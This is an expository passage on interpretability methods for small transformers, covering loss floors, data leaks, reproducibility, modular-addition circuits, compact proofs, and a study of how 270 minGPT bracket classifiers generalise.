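Microgpt normally learns to predict every token, brackets included. In the parentheses task this reveals information about nesting, even though the verdicts are ambiguous, because the choice of training strings depends on nesting. Suppose the first 13 brackets of a string are seven opening and six closing, and the running count has dropped below zero. A closing bracket would complete a diagnostic string, and the training data contain none, so the last bracket is always an opening one. If the count has never dropped below zero, either bracket can follow. To predict the last bracket well, a model has to distinguish these cases, which requires keeping track of nesting.

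Computing the loss on the verdict alone fixes this and needs only a small code change. Butoi and colleagues also train their networks mainly to give a verdict. They find that adding next-symbol prediction as a second objective sometimes helps, though no single combination of objectives is best for every language and architecture. In an ambiguous task, the second objective could help by giving the network information that the researcher meant to withhold.

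Another reason to score the verdict separately is that a model can have an almost ideal average loss without learning anything about the task. If all 13,381 strings are equally likely, a perfect model has an average loss of ln 13,381 / 16, or 0.594, over its 16 predictions. A model that predicted the brackets perfectly but gave every string the same 3.2% chance of a yes would reach 0.603. On the verdict alone, the perfect model's loss would be 0 and the other model's would be 0.142.

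Researchers can calculate this floor if they know the data distribution, even when the rule is partly random. If they flipped one label in 20 at random, the lowest possible average loss on the verdict for new strings would be 0.199. A training loss well below that would show that the model had memorised some of the flips.

In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) used a probabilistic grammar to generate 7.5 million sentences that resemble English. They derived the grammar, which has about 2.5 million rules, from 500,000 parsed sentences from books. Because they had the grammar, they could calculate the true probability of each next word. The lowest possible perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, was 183.1. A GPT-2-style model with 12.7 million parameters reached 192.8, so its loss was about 0.05 above the minimum.

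When Jumelet and Zuidema trained the same kind of model on the original sentences, it reached a perplexity of 115.0. The 192.8 on the artificial text was higher because that text was harder to predict, as the grammar had lost some of the cues in real English. The floor shows that the model had learned the artificial text almost as well as any model could. The floor has some sampling error, because the calculation was so slow that they ran it on only 1,100 words.

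### Leaks, cues and stopping too early

Balancing the labels can cause a leak between the training and validation sets. If the researcher copies each nested string 30 times before splitting the list at random, practically every nested string ends up in training, and most end up in validation too. A model that has memorised them appears to generalise. Splitting the list of distinct strings before copying any of them prevents this. Jumelet and Zuidema allow repeated sentences within a set, because removing them would distort the grammar's probabilities, but never let two sets share a sentence.

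Shuffling the labels among the distinct strings and training again can reveal such a leak. The model then has no rule to learn, so its accuracy on balanced validation data should be about 50%. If accuracy is clearly higher, the sets share strings. A leak from the diagnostic set is harder to notice because its main symptom, nearly every seed learning nesting, could also be a real result. A few lines of code can check that the two sets have no string in common.

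Length can also reveal the label. The generator in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* picks a length, makes a random string with the required label and discards it if it is already in the dataset. Few short strings are nested, so the generator soon runs out of new ones. At length 14 there can be at most 429 positives, while the procedure should yield roughly 4,000 negatives, so a short string is probably a negative. This cue is far too weak to explain the models' 99% accuracy, but it could affect what they learn early in training. To find such cues, a researcher can fit a simple classifier to the length alone, or to the bracket at one position, and check whether its accuracy exceeds 50%.

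Using a single length removes the cue, but it also means the researcher couldn't test whether the trained model's rule held on longer strings, because microgpt has no embedding for a seventeenth position.

Researchers often stop training once the validation loss stops improving. The runs in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, for example, end after 7,000 steps without improvement. This can be too early when the data is ambiguous, because the validation strings cannot distinguish the rival rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, the models that settled on nesting often did so long after their validation accuracy levelled off. If a model's answers on the diagnostic set are still changing between saved copies, training probably stopped too early. It is better to fix a generous number of steps in advance and record those answers throughout, without using them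 to decide when to stop.

### Making the run repeatable

A rerun requires the exact lists of training and held-out strings, the software versions and the type of hardware, as well as the data rule, architecture, training procedure and seeds. The hardware matters because a graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel, in an order that may vary. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so a different order can change the last digits.

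Such tiny differences can grow during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) took pairs of identical networks, slightly altered one of each pair, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce two different models, though this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing even one bit of the initial parameters leads to a vastly different final model.

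Setting a seed does not prevent this. PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across versions or platforms, or between CPUs and GPUs. Even on one machine, three of PyTorch's four methods for computing attention are non-deterministic by default when calculating gradients. The setting `use_deterministic_algorithms` makes them deterministic or disables them, but usually slows computation. Python, NumPy and the data-loading processes may each need a seed as well.

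*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, which means getting it on different hardware too. A CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. For their 1.6-billion-parameter model, Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library that performs each sum in a fixed order on all three and computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. They also made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines.

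A tiny model needs much less engineering. The researcher can generate the initial weights and the order of the strings once, save both to a file and load them on any machine, so that only rounding can differ. Microgpt also avoids most rounding differences, because it does its sums one after another in plain Python. *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, a commented notebook copy of microgpt, keeps the original seed. Its final printed loss matches the one Kartones obtained, and it generates some of the same names as the original.

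A researcher can test for non-determinism by running the same seed twice and comparing every final weight. If the weights differ, a count over hundreds of runs may still be sound, since the hardware has only added another source of random variation. But if a single run produced an unusual circuit, training again from its seed might not reproduce it. The researcher should therefore save the final weights of every run at Python's full precision of eight bytes each, which takes about 28 kilobytes per run for the one-layer parentheses model.

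## Finding the mechanism and checking it on every input

Once the final weights are saved, the researcher can start looking for the mechanism. The most thoroughly studied example is modular addition. For instance, 100 + 20 modulo 113 is 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. Researchers have revised their explanations of how networks do modular addition and other group operations several times since 2023.

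### A network that generalises late

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to read two numbers and an equals sign and give the sum modulo 113. It has vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, with roughly 227,000 parameters in total. The researchers trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs, some 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

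Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes over the training data, test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. This is grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. It is puzzling because the training loss is already close to zero by then, so the training examples have little effect on the weights.

### Adding by rotation

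The network places the numbers on a circle. It uses several whole numbers *k*, called frequencies, and for each one it puts the number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The embedding stores this position as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Attention and the MLP then combine the positions of *a* and *b* according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

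sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The result is the position of the sum. Since a full turn leads back to the starting point, the remainder takes care of itself. For each candidate answer *c*, the output matrix then computes a score:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder.

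For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With *k* = 1, each step round the circle is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees. In (cosine, sine) coordinates, 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give the cosine of the sum as 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the sine as 0.88 + 0.10 ≈ 0.97 (the terms are rounded). This is the position of 2, at 102.9 degrees.

| Candidate answer | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 2 | Score, *k* = 3 | Total |
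|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but only narrowly. Modulo 113 with *k* = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the wrong answers next to it would score 0.998. Adding up several frequencies widens the margin, because wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 16 away from it, would score 2.59.

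### The evidence for it

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the embeddings, and later parts of the network used five of those. A memorised table would have no such pattern. The matrix that maps the MLP's neurons to the output scores was almost entirely made up of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

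The researchers also intervened on the network, because regular patterns in the weights do not prove that the network depends on them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, and removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. When they deleted the part of the MLP's activity that lies along the ten waves, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) of uniform guessing.

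They then used the mechanism to follow grokking during training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies, and excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when only those five are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell together with training loss, so the network was fitting the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The network was switching from its memorised answers to the trigonometric algorithm. Test loss dropped only after that, while weight decay was removing the rest of the memorised solution.

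Weight decay probably drives the switch, because the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. However, both measures require the final network's frequencies, so they can be used to explain a jump afterwards but not to predict when it will come.

The structure may form even in networks that never generalise. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines simpler networks without attention, some of them trained on so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.40%. The researchers extracted the phase of each neuron's wave (how far it is shifted along the number line) and built idealised networks with the same phases, which reached 95.8% accuracy. Some of that accuracy must come from the idealised design, which already assumes the right kind of algorithm. But the design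 doesn't specify the phases, so the failed networks must have learned useful ones.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the trigonometric algorithm the "clock" and found that similar networks could add in another way. They compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, an ordinary one and one whose attention weights were constant. The clock requires multiplying cosines and sines, which attention can do. Without adjustable attention, the second network seemed to use a different procedure, which they called the "pizza".

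A pizza network also starts with numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between *a* and *b*. The midpoint lies inside the circle at

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line a midpoint is on. This takes an absolute value, which an MLP can compute easily. The resulting score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|.

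The extra factor lets us tell the two procedures apart. Modulo 7, the pairs 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 all give 2, and with *k* = 1 a clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time. A pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.90 and 0.22, because the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers move apart on the circle. Using several frequencies can compensate, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one of its circles, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three.

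With a single circle in place, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The pizza formula's better fit showed that the variation the clock formula missed was systematic. A researcher who knew only the clock formula might have dismissed that variation as noise and accepted 75% as a decent fit.

### The search for a common description

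In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the two procedures are versions of a more general algorithm related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which one can identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. Their argument matters because the two procedures had seemed to be evidence that networks trained on one task would not converge on one solution.

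Because 113 is prime, a network cannot split the problem exactly into smaller remainders, but its frequencies do something similar. At frequency 14, numbers 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. A neuron of that frequency that responds to 20 therefore responds almost as strongly to 12 and 28. At frequency 35, the neighbours are 42 apart. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different scattered set of numbers, and only the right answer is near the middle of every set.

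McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies this takes. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 113 have at least a 50% chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by more than a tenth of the top score. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus to 12,769 doubles it to eight. Their networks, which had one to four layers, followed this trend. The description is general because it leaves out the steps in which the clock and the pizza differ.

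Some of the same researchers later disputed that there are two procedures at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They looked at the inputs to all the MLP neurons of one frequency together, and in both networks these inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that the pizza's midpoints make. They found the same similarity across hundreds of their own networks and concluded that the clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally. However, Zhong and colleagues had compared output scores and how those scores respond to each input, and two networks could share a disc near the start and still differ in those respects.

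He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* how neurons work together in a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron settles on one frequency, and the phase of its output wave is twice that of its input wave. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the phases of neurons with the same frequency are evenly spread, so their errors cancel, much as in a majority vote. Early in training, the frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned comes to dominate.

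*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) objects that this analysis assumes what it should explain, because it writes the weights as waves from the beginning. Training won't necessarily find waves just because they can solve the task, so the paper tries to derive the waves from the training data.

The choice of waves matters for multiplication too. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites an earlier study of transformers trained on polynomials, including multiplication, that found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. The newer paper relabels each number by its exponent, which turns multiplication into addition and can reveal a mechanism that otherwise looks like noise. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6.

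The most recent study, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, November 2026), trained networks on arithmetic modulo 31 with many different learning rules, each combining an optimiser with a method of passing the error signal back to each neuron. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm, and none produced the pizza algorithm. But the number of neurons carrying out the algorithm varied widely, so a list of the neurons in a circuit partly reflects the learning rule. The study measured this number as (Σ*a*)² / Σ*a*², where *a* is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights. Ordinary training with Adam used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Giving every neuron an error signal of equal size raised this to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

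### Checking every input

Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs with 113 output scores each, about 1.44 million numbers in all. A laptop can quickly compute them and compare each one with a formula. This makes a claim about a mechanism easy to refute, because one exception is enough and the search covers every input.

The same is possible for strings of 14 parentheses. Suppose a researcher believes that a model trained on this task keeps a running count and bases its answer on the count's lowest and final values. These two values occur in only 64 combinations across all 16,384 strings. The researcher can choose one string for each combination, copy the internal vector that supposedly holds the two values, and patch it into the run on every string, which takes 64 × 16,384 = 1,048,576 patched runs. If the model has learned nesting, it should answer yes when the patched vector comes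 from a string whose lowest and final counts are both zero, and no otherwise.

A random sample might miss rare failures. If the claim failed on only five strings, a sample of 1,000 would miss all five nearly three-quarters of the time. Checking every string would find them, and what they have in common might point to the mistake in the claim.

### Proving a bound from the mechanism

Checking every input takes far more compute as inputs get longer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 such sequences, and each additional number would multiply the total by 64. They asked whether understanding the mechanism could replace most of the checking and still guarantee a minimum accuracy.

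Gross and colleagues' models have one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 11, 12, 13, the 13 gets about 71% of the attention, and even in 12, 12, 12, 13 it gets just over half. Copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of those. They worked this out on one model and then confirmed it on all 151 models they trained with different seeds.

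A compact proof is a calculation on the weights that never overstates the model's accuracy. If the explanation leaves out part of the model, the proof assumes that part lowers accuracy as much as possible. The brute-force proof needs no explanation, because it runs the model on every sequence. The next proof in the table treats the head's two functions separately and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. The remaining two rely more on the explanation and do less checking.

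| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with two matrices simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proofs give much lower guarantees, almost zero in some versions, mainly because of small, irregular terms in the weights that nobody can explain. In practice these terms largely cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all shift the output in the wrong direction.

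When a model is small enough for brute force, its accuracy can be measured without a compact proof. The proof is still useful as a test of the explanation, since a mistaken account of the mechanism would give a poor bound. But the bound could also be poor only because the worst case the proof allows for is much worse than anything the model does.

### Writing the weights by hand

Someone who understands how a network solves a task should be able to write down weights that solve it, without training. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) does this for modular addition in a simple network. Its formula for the weights uses waves of every frequency and sets their phases so that the waves reinforce each other only at the right answer.

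In 2026, researchers posed a public challenge of this kind for memorisation. The task pairs random tokens with random labels, so there is no rule to discover. Entrants may use any formula or combinatorial method, but not gradient descent, to set the weights of a network with one hidden layer. The aim is to store as many pairs as a trained network of the same size.

The group's own method gives each label a set of neurons with negative weights to that label's score, and chooses the input weights so that these neurons are inactive for every pair with that label. The right label therefore scores exactly zero, and a wrong label usually scores below zero because some of its neurons are active. At 90% accuracy, trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many pairs as the handwritten ones. Training only the output weights reduced the gap to about 3.5 times. When every answer had to be right, the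 handwritten networks fell further behind as the size increased.

The gap roughly measures what researchers don't yet understand about how networks store facts. Closing it would not be enough to explain how trained networks do this, because handwritten weights, like the ones Tracr compiles, may look nothing like trained ones. For that reason, the group had not adopted another construction that seemed to store more.

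### When several explanations fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every candidate circuit.

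Many different parts of the network could each compute XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons in a single part could often be interpreted in several ways. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking whether either input is true without the other. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values between runs, and both passed perfectly, each in more than one place.

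XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are just 16 ways to copy a value from one run into another, and a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A task with thousands of inputs should rule out more explanations. But the researchers had already tried every input, so the problem is not simply a lack of data. They suggest either accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, or requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

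### Information that a model holds but may not use

A common way to look for a mechanism is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts some quantity from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether the model also uses it. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer and 15,000 to 138,000 parameters on nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent bracket that is still open.

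Their probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested and, with less success on unfamiliar strings, how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. But removing the directions the probes found barely changed the model's accuracy. The second layer's attention was crucial. It went almost entirely to the most recent open bracket, and blocking that one connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

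When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found evidence that depth and distance help determine where the second layer attends, so we can't conclude that the model ignores them. Tests of whether a model uses some information can give different results depending on where the researcher removes it.

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model with 599,296 parameters that adds three-digit numbers. Probes could read the carried digits almost perfectly, but some mechanisms that at first looked convincing failed when tested on new sums. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* similarly reports that some attention heads predicted a model's rule without causing it.

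Attention patterns can mislead in the opposite way, by looking meaningless in a model that works. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer transformer can predict brackets optimally even if its second layer attends equally to everything. A matched pair of brackets doesn't affect what may follow, so the model only needs their contributions to cancel out. The remainder comes from the brackets that are still open, and the MLP can compute the prediction from it. In their experiments, models with at least 97% accuracy typically did not attend mainly to the most recent open bracket.

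Sharma and colleagues did find that pattern in their models, so ordinary training can lead to either solution. Someone who looked only at the attention weights might recognise the mechanism in one model and conclude that another had none.

### A control for ablation

Removing any attention heads usually does some harm, so before claiming that particular heads form a circuit, a researcher should also remove the same number of other heads from the same layers and compare the effects. The layers have to match because some affect the output more than others.

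Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, applied this control to a model with 51 million parameters, trained on TinyStories mixed with a task that required recalling a code word from earlier in the text. Four of the 16 heads in the first layer appeared to do the recalling.

| Heads removed from the first layer | Recall accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four suspected heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
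| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 | 12.9% | 3.96 |

Removing either set of four heads did about the same damage to the prediction of ordinary text, but only removing the suspected heads affected recall. Removing the suspected heads one at a time would have given a much weaker result, because removing the most important one lowered accuracy only to 59.6%. The finding is specific to this model, since Xu identified a different set of heads for each of six seeds.

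The control matters more when the comparison is less clear-cut. In a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Xu removed six heads that seemed to contribute to induction, and accuracy fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing six random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6%, so about a third of the drop would have occurred with other heads.

A single random set of heads could be unusually harmless or harmful. In the smaller model, a researcher could test all 495 ways to choose four of the other 12 heads in the first layer. Microgpt has only four heads, which leaves three controls for any one of them, so the suspected head would do the most damage one time in four by chance alone.

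## Predicting how a model will generalise: a study of 270 minGPT classifiers

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li and colleagues examined how small bracket classifiers process strings like their training data, and used this to try to predict which rule each model would apply to a kind of string it had never seen. Ablation, by contrast, tests what a part of a model does on the inputs at hand. The study combines the steps described so far: a written rule, ambiguous training data, a diagnostic set and many repeated runs. Li and colleagues have since added a second group of models.

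### Two rules and 270 models

In a string of *n* brackets, let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j*. The depth at position *j* is *d*(*j*) = *o*(*j*) − *c*(*j*), which is the running count from the 14-bracket example. The two rules are:

- **Equal-count:** answer yes if *d*(*n*) = 0, and no otherwise.
- **Nested:** answer yes if *d*(*n*) = 0 and *d*(*j*) ≥ 0 at every position *j*, and no otherwise.

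A position with a negative depth is a violation, such as the third bracket of `())(`, whose depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0.

Half of the training strings satisfy both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, and half satisfy neither. The 1,000 diagnostic strings satisfy only the equal-count rule. Li and colleagues treat "no" as the right answer for these strings, so a model that applies the equal-count rule scores 0% and a model that has learned nesting scores 100%.

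The researchers built the models with minGPT, using vectors of 64 numbers. They tried every combination of one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads, and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. They trained each of these 18 combinations from five sets of initial weights, with three orders of the training data for each set, which makes 270 models. Because the initial weights and the data order had separate seeds, they could compare the effects of the two, and found that both mattered about equally. This comparison isn't possible in microgpt, which has a single seed.

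The models have about 53,000, 103,000 or 153,000 parameters, depending on depth, and each was trained on a million strings, counting repeats. Training all of them, plus some recurrent networks for comparison, took about 25 hours on an H100 data-centre graphics processor, or less than six minutes per model.

### The same training score, different rules

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but their accuracy on the diagnostic set ranged from 0% to 100%.

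| Layers | Models | Scored exactly 0% | Scored 90% or more | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | Counts, or goes by the first bracket |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | Leans towards nesting |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | Varies widely |

Only three models rejected every diagnostic string, so a model described as having "learned nesting" has usually learned an approximation to it. None of the one-layer models learned nesting, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' result that nesting requires two levels of counting. The number of heads made no detectable difference.

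Weight decay favoured different rules at different depths. All 60 one-layer models trained with it learned to count. Among the two-layer models, it made nesting more likely, and all 30 trained at the strongest setting leaned towards nesting. A researcher who had studied only one depth could easily have concluded that weight decay favours the same rule at every depth.

The recurrent networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Every LSTM scored above 60% on the diagnostic set, and none learned to count. The ambiguous data therefore didn't favour counting in general, and the transformer's architecture contributed to its tendency to count.

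### A rule left over from early training

Eighteen of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay scored about 55%. These models accepted a diagnostic string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. Their answers to individual strings were nearly identical, which would be unlikely if they were guessing.

The 55% follows from the data, because (*m* + 1)/(2*m*) of the strings of 2*m* brackets that have equal counts but don't nest begin with a closing bracket. This is 57% for 14 brackets and 55% for 20, which is close to the average length in the study. On training-like strings, the same models must have used something better than the first bracket, which alone would leave them far below 99%. Overall, they behaved as if they required equal counts and an opening bracket at the start, which is one of the four rules that fit the 14-bracket training data perfectly.

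Most one-layer models seem to go through a phase of relying on the first bracket, a shortcut that scores about 75% on balanced data. Models trained with weight decay later stopped relying on it. Without weight decay, nothing forced the model to remove a circuit that no longer affected its training score, and in 18 cases the circuit still determined the answer on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues call such a circuit vestigial.

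The researchers are cautious about the evidence for this phase because they saved only five copies of each model during training and could check answers string by string only at those points. At other points, they inferred the rule from a score near 55%, which can be misleading. Some two- and three-layer models also passed through 55%, but the saved copies show that they weren't using the first bracket.

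Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the study, had argued for this kind of check in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). Saphra compares some structures in trained networks to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function, and advises researchers to repeat any analysis on copies of the model saved earlier in training. In one of Saphra's projects, text classifiers trained with different seeds had fallen into clusters that generalised differently. Before treating the clusters as separate outcomes, the team had to rule out that the models in one were just slower to reach the other. Some models did move to the better cluster, but others became more entrenched in the one they were in.

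Class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one category of input, are an earlier example. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing them did more damage early in training than later, except in the last part of the network, where they stayed important. These neurons had looked ideal to interpret because a person can easily say what each one responds to, but Biderman and colleagues conclude that they are largely left over from early training and a poor guide to how a good model works.

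### Heads that track depth

To predict which rule a model would use, Li and colleagues checked whether any of its attention heads distinguished violations from other brackets at the marker that ends each string, where the model outputs its classification. They call a head hierarchical if it does so consistently on at least 80% of the strings that contain both. One type of hierarchical head, the violation-detecting head, attends more to violations. The other, the sign-matching head, attends more to violations if the last bracket is one, and to the other brackets if it isn't.

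| String | Depths | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())(((` (training-like) | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | The third bracket | All but the third |
| `(())))` (training-like) | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | The last two | The last two |
| `())(` (diagnostic) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | The third bracket | All but the third |

Both types appear mainly in models with two or three layers, presumably because an earlier layer has to work out the depths first.

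A model with at least one such head on training-like strings usually went on to prefer nesting. Among the 180 two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the diagnostic strings. That figure overstates how well the heads predict nesting, because two-layer models tend towards nesting anyway. But the heads also separated models with the same depth and weight decay. In every multilayer setting where the seeds produced both outcomes, the median model without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of the models with one.

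The heads identified only 68% of the models that preferred nesting. The rest may not need such a head. If every head attends equally to all the brackets so far, and an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, the first layer's average at position *j* is *d*(*j*)/*j*, which is negative exactly where there is a violation. The MLP can turn this into a flag of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The second layer averages the flags, and the result is zero only if the string has no violations. For `())(` the first averages are 1, 0, −⅓ and 0, and the flags average ¼, so the model should reject the string. Wen and colleagues had already proved that equal attention can be enough for a closely related task.

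### Forecasts for models held out

A pattern found in 180 models might not hold for new ones, so the revised study fits its predictors on some models and tests them on others. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictor | 120 random models held out | One combination of depth and weight decay held out |
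|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings of a new model alone give the best forecast of how it will generalise if the predictor's training data includes that combination of settings. They are nearly useless for other combinations, but the model's internals still carry information about how it will generalise.

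The middle row weakens the case for interpretation in particular. A standard machine-learning method did at least as well as the hierarchical heads by combining statistics such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. It had no information about depth or violations. A person can understand the hierarchical heads, which is an advantage, but the forecast doesn't depend on that understanding.

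### Removing the heads

The obvious explanation for the forecast is that hierarchical heads carry out the nested rule. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention weights with equal weights. They changed all the heads because some models had no hierarchical heads and others had several, so the intervention would have varied between models if they had removed only those.

Accuracy on training-like strings fell by only about 0.5% on average, probably because counting is enough to classify all of those strings and a model can count with equal attention. The effects on the diagnostic strings were large. Models whose heads detected violations on these strings became worse at rejecting them, while models with sign-matching heads became better. So sign-matching heads were associated with nesting, even though models that had them followed the nested rule more closely without them.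 Removing one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, had the same effects but weaker.

The definition of a sign-matching head may explain this. Every diagnostic string ends at depth zero, so its last bracket is never a violation, and the head attends more to brackets that are not violations. This leaves less attention for the violations, which are the only evidence against the string. Li and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest that these heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings, but they reject the idea that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay makes them more common.

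The study classifies heads twice, once by their attention on training-like strings and once by their attention on diagnostic strings. Only heads that were sign-matching on the diagnostic strings interfered with nesting. The forecast uses the classification from training-like strings, and removing heads classified that way tended to reduce nesting, whichever type they were. The gap between correlation and cause is therefore narrower for the forecast than the most striking result suggests.

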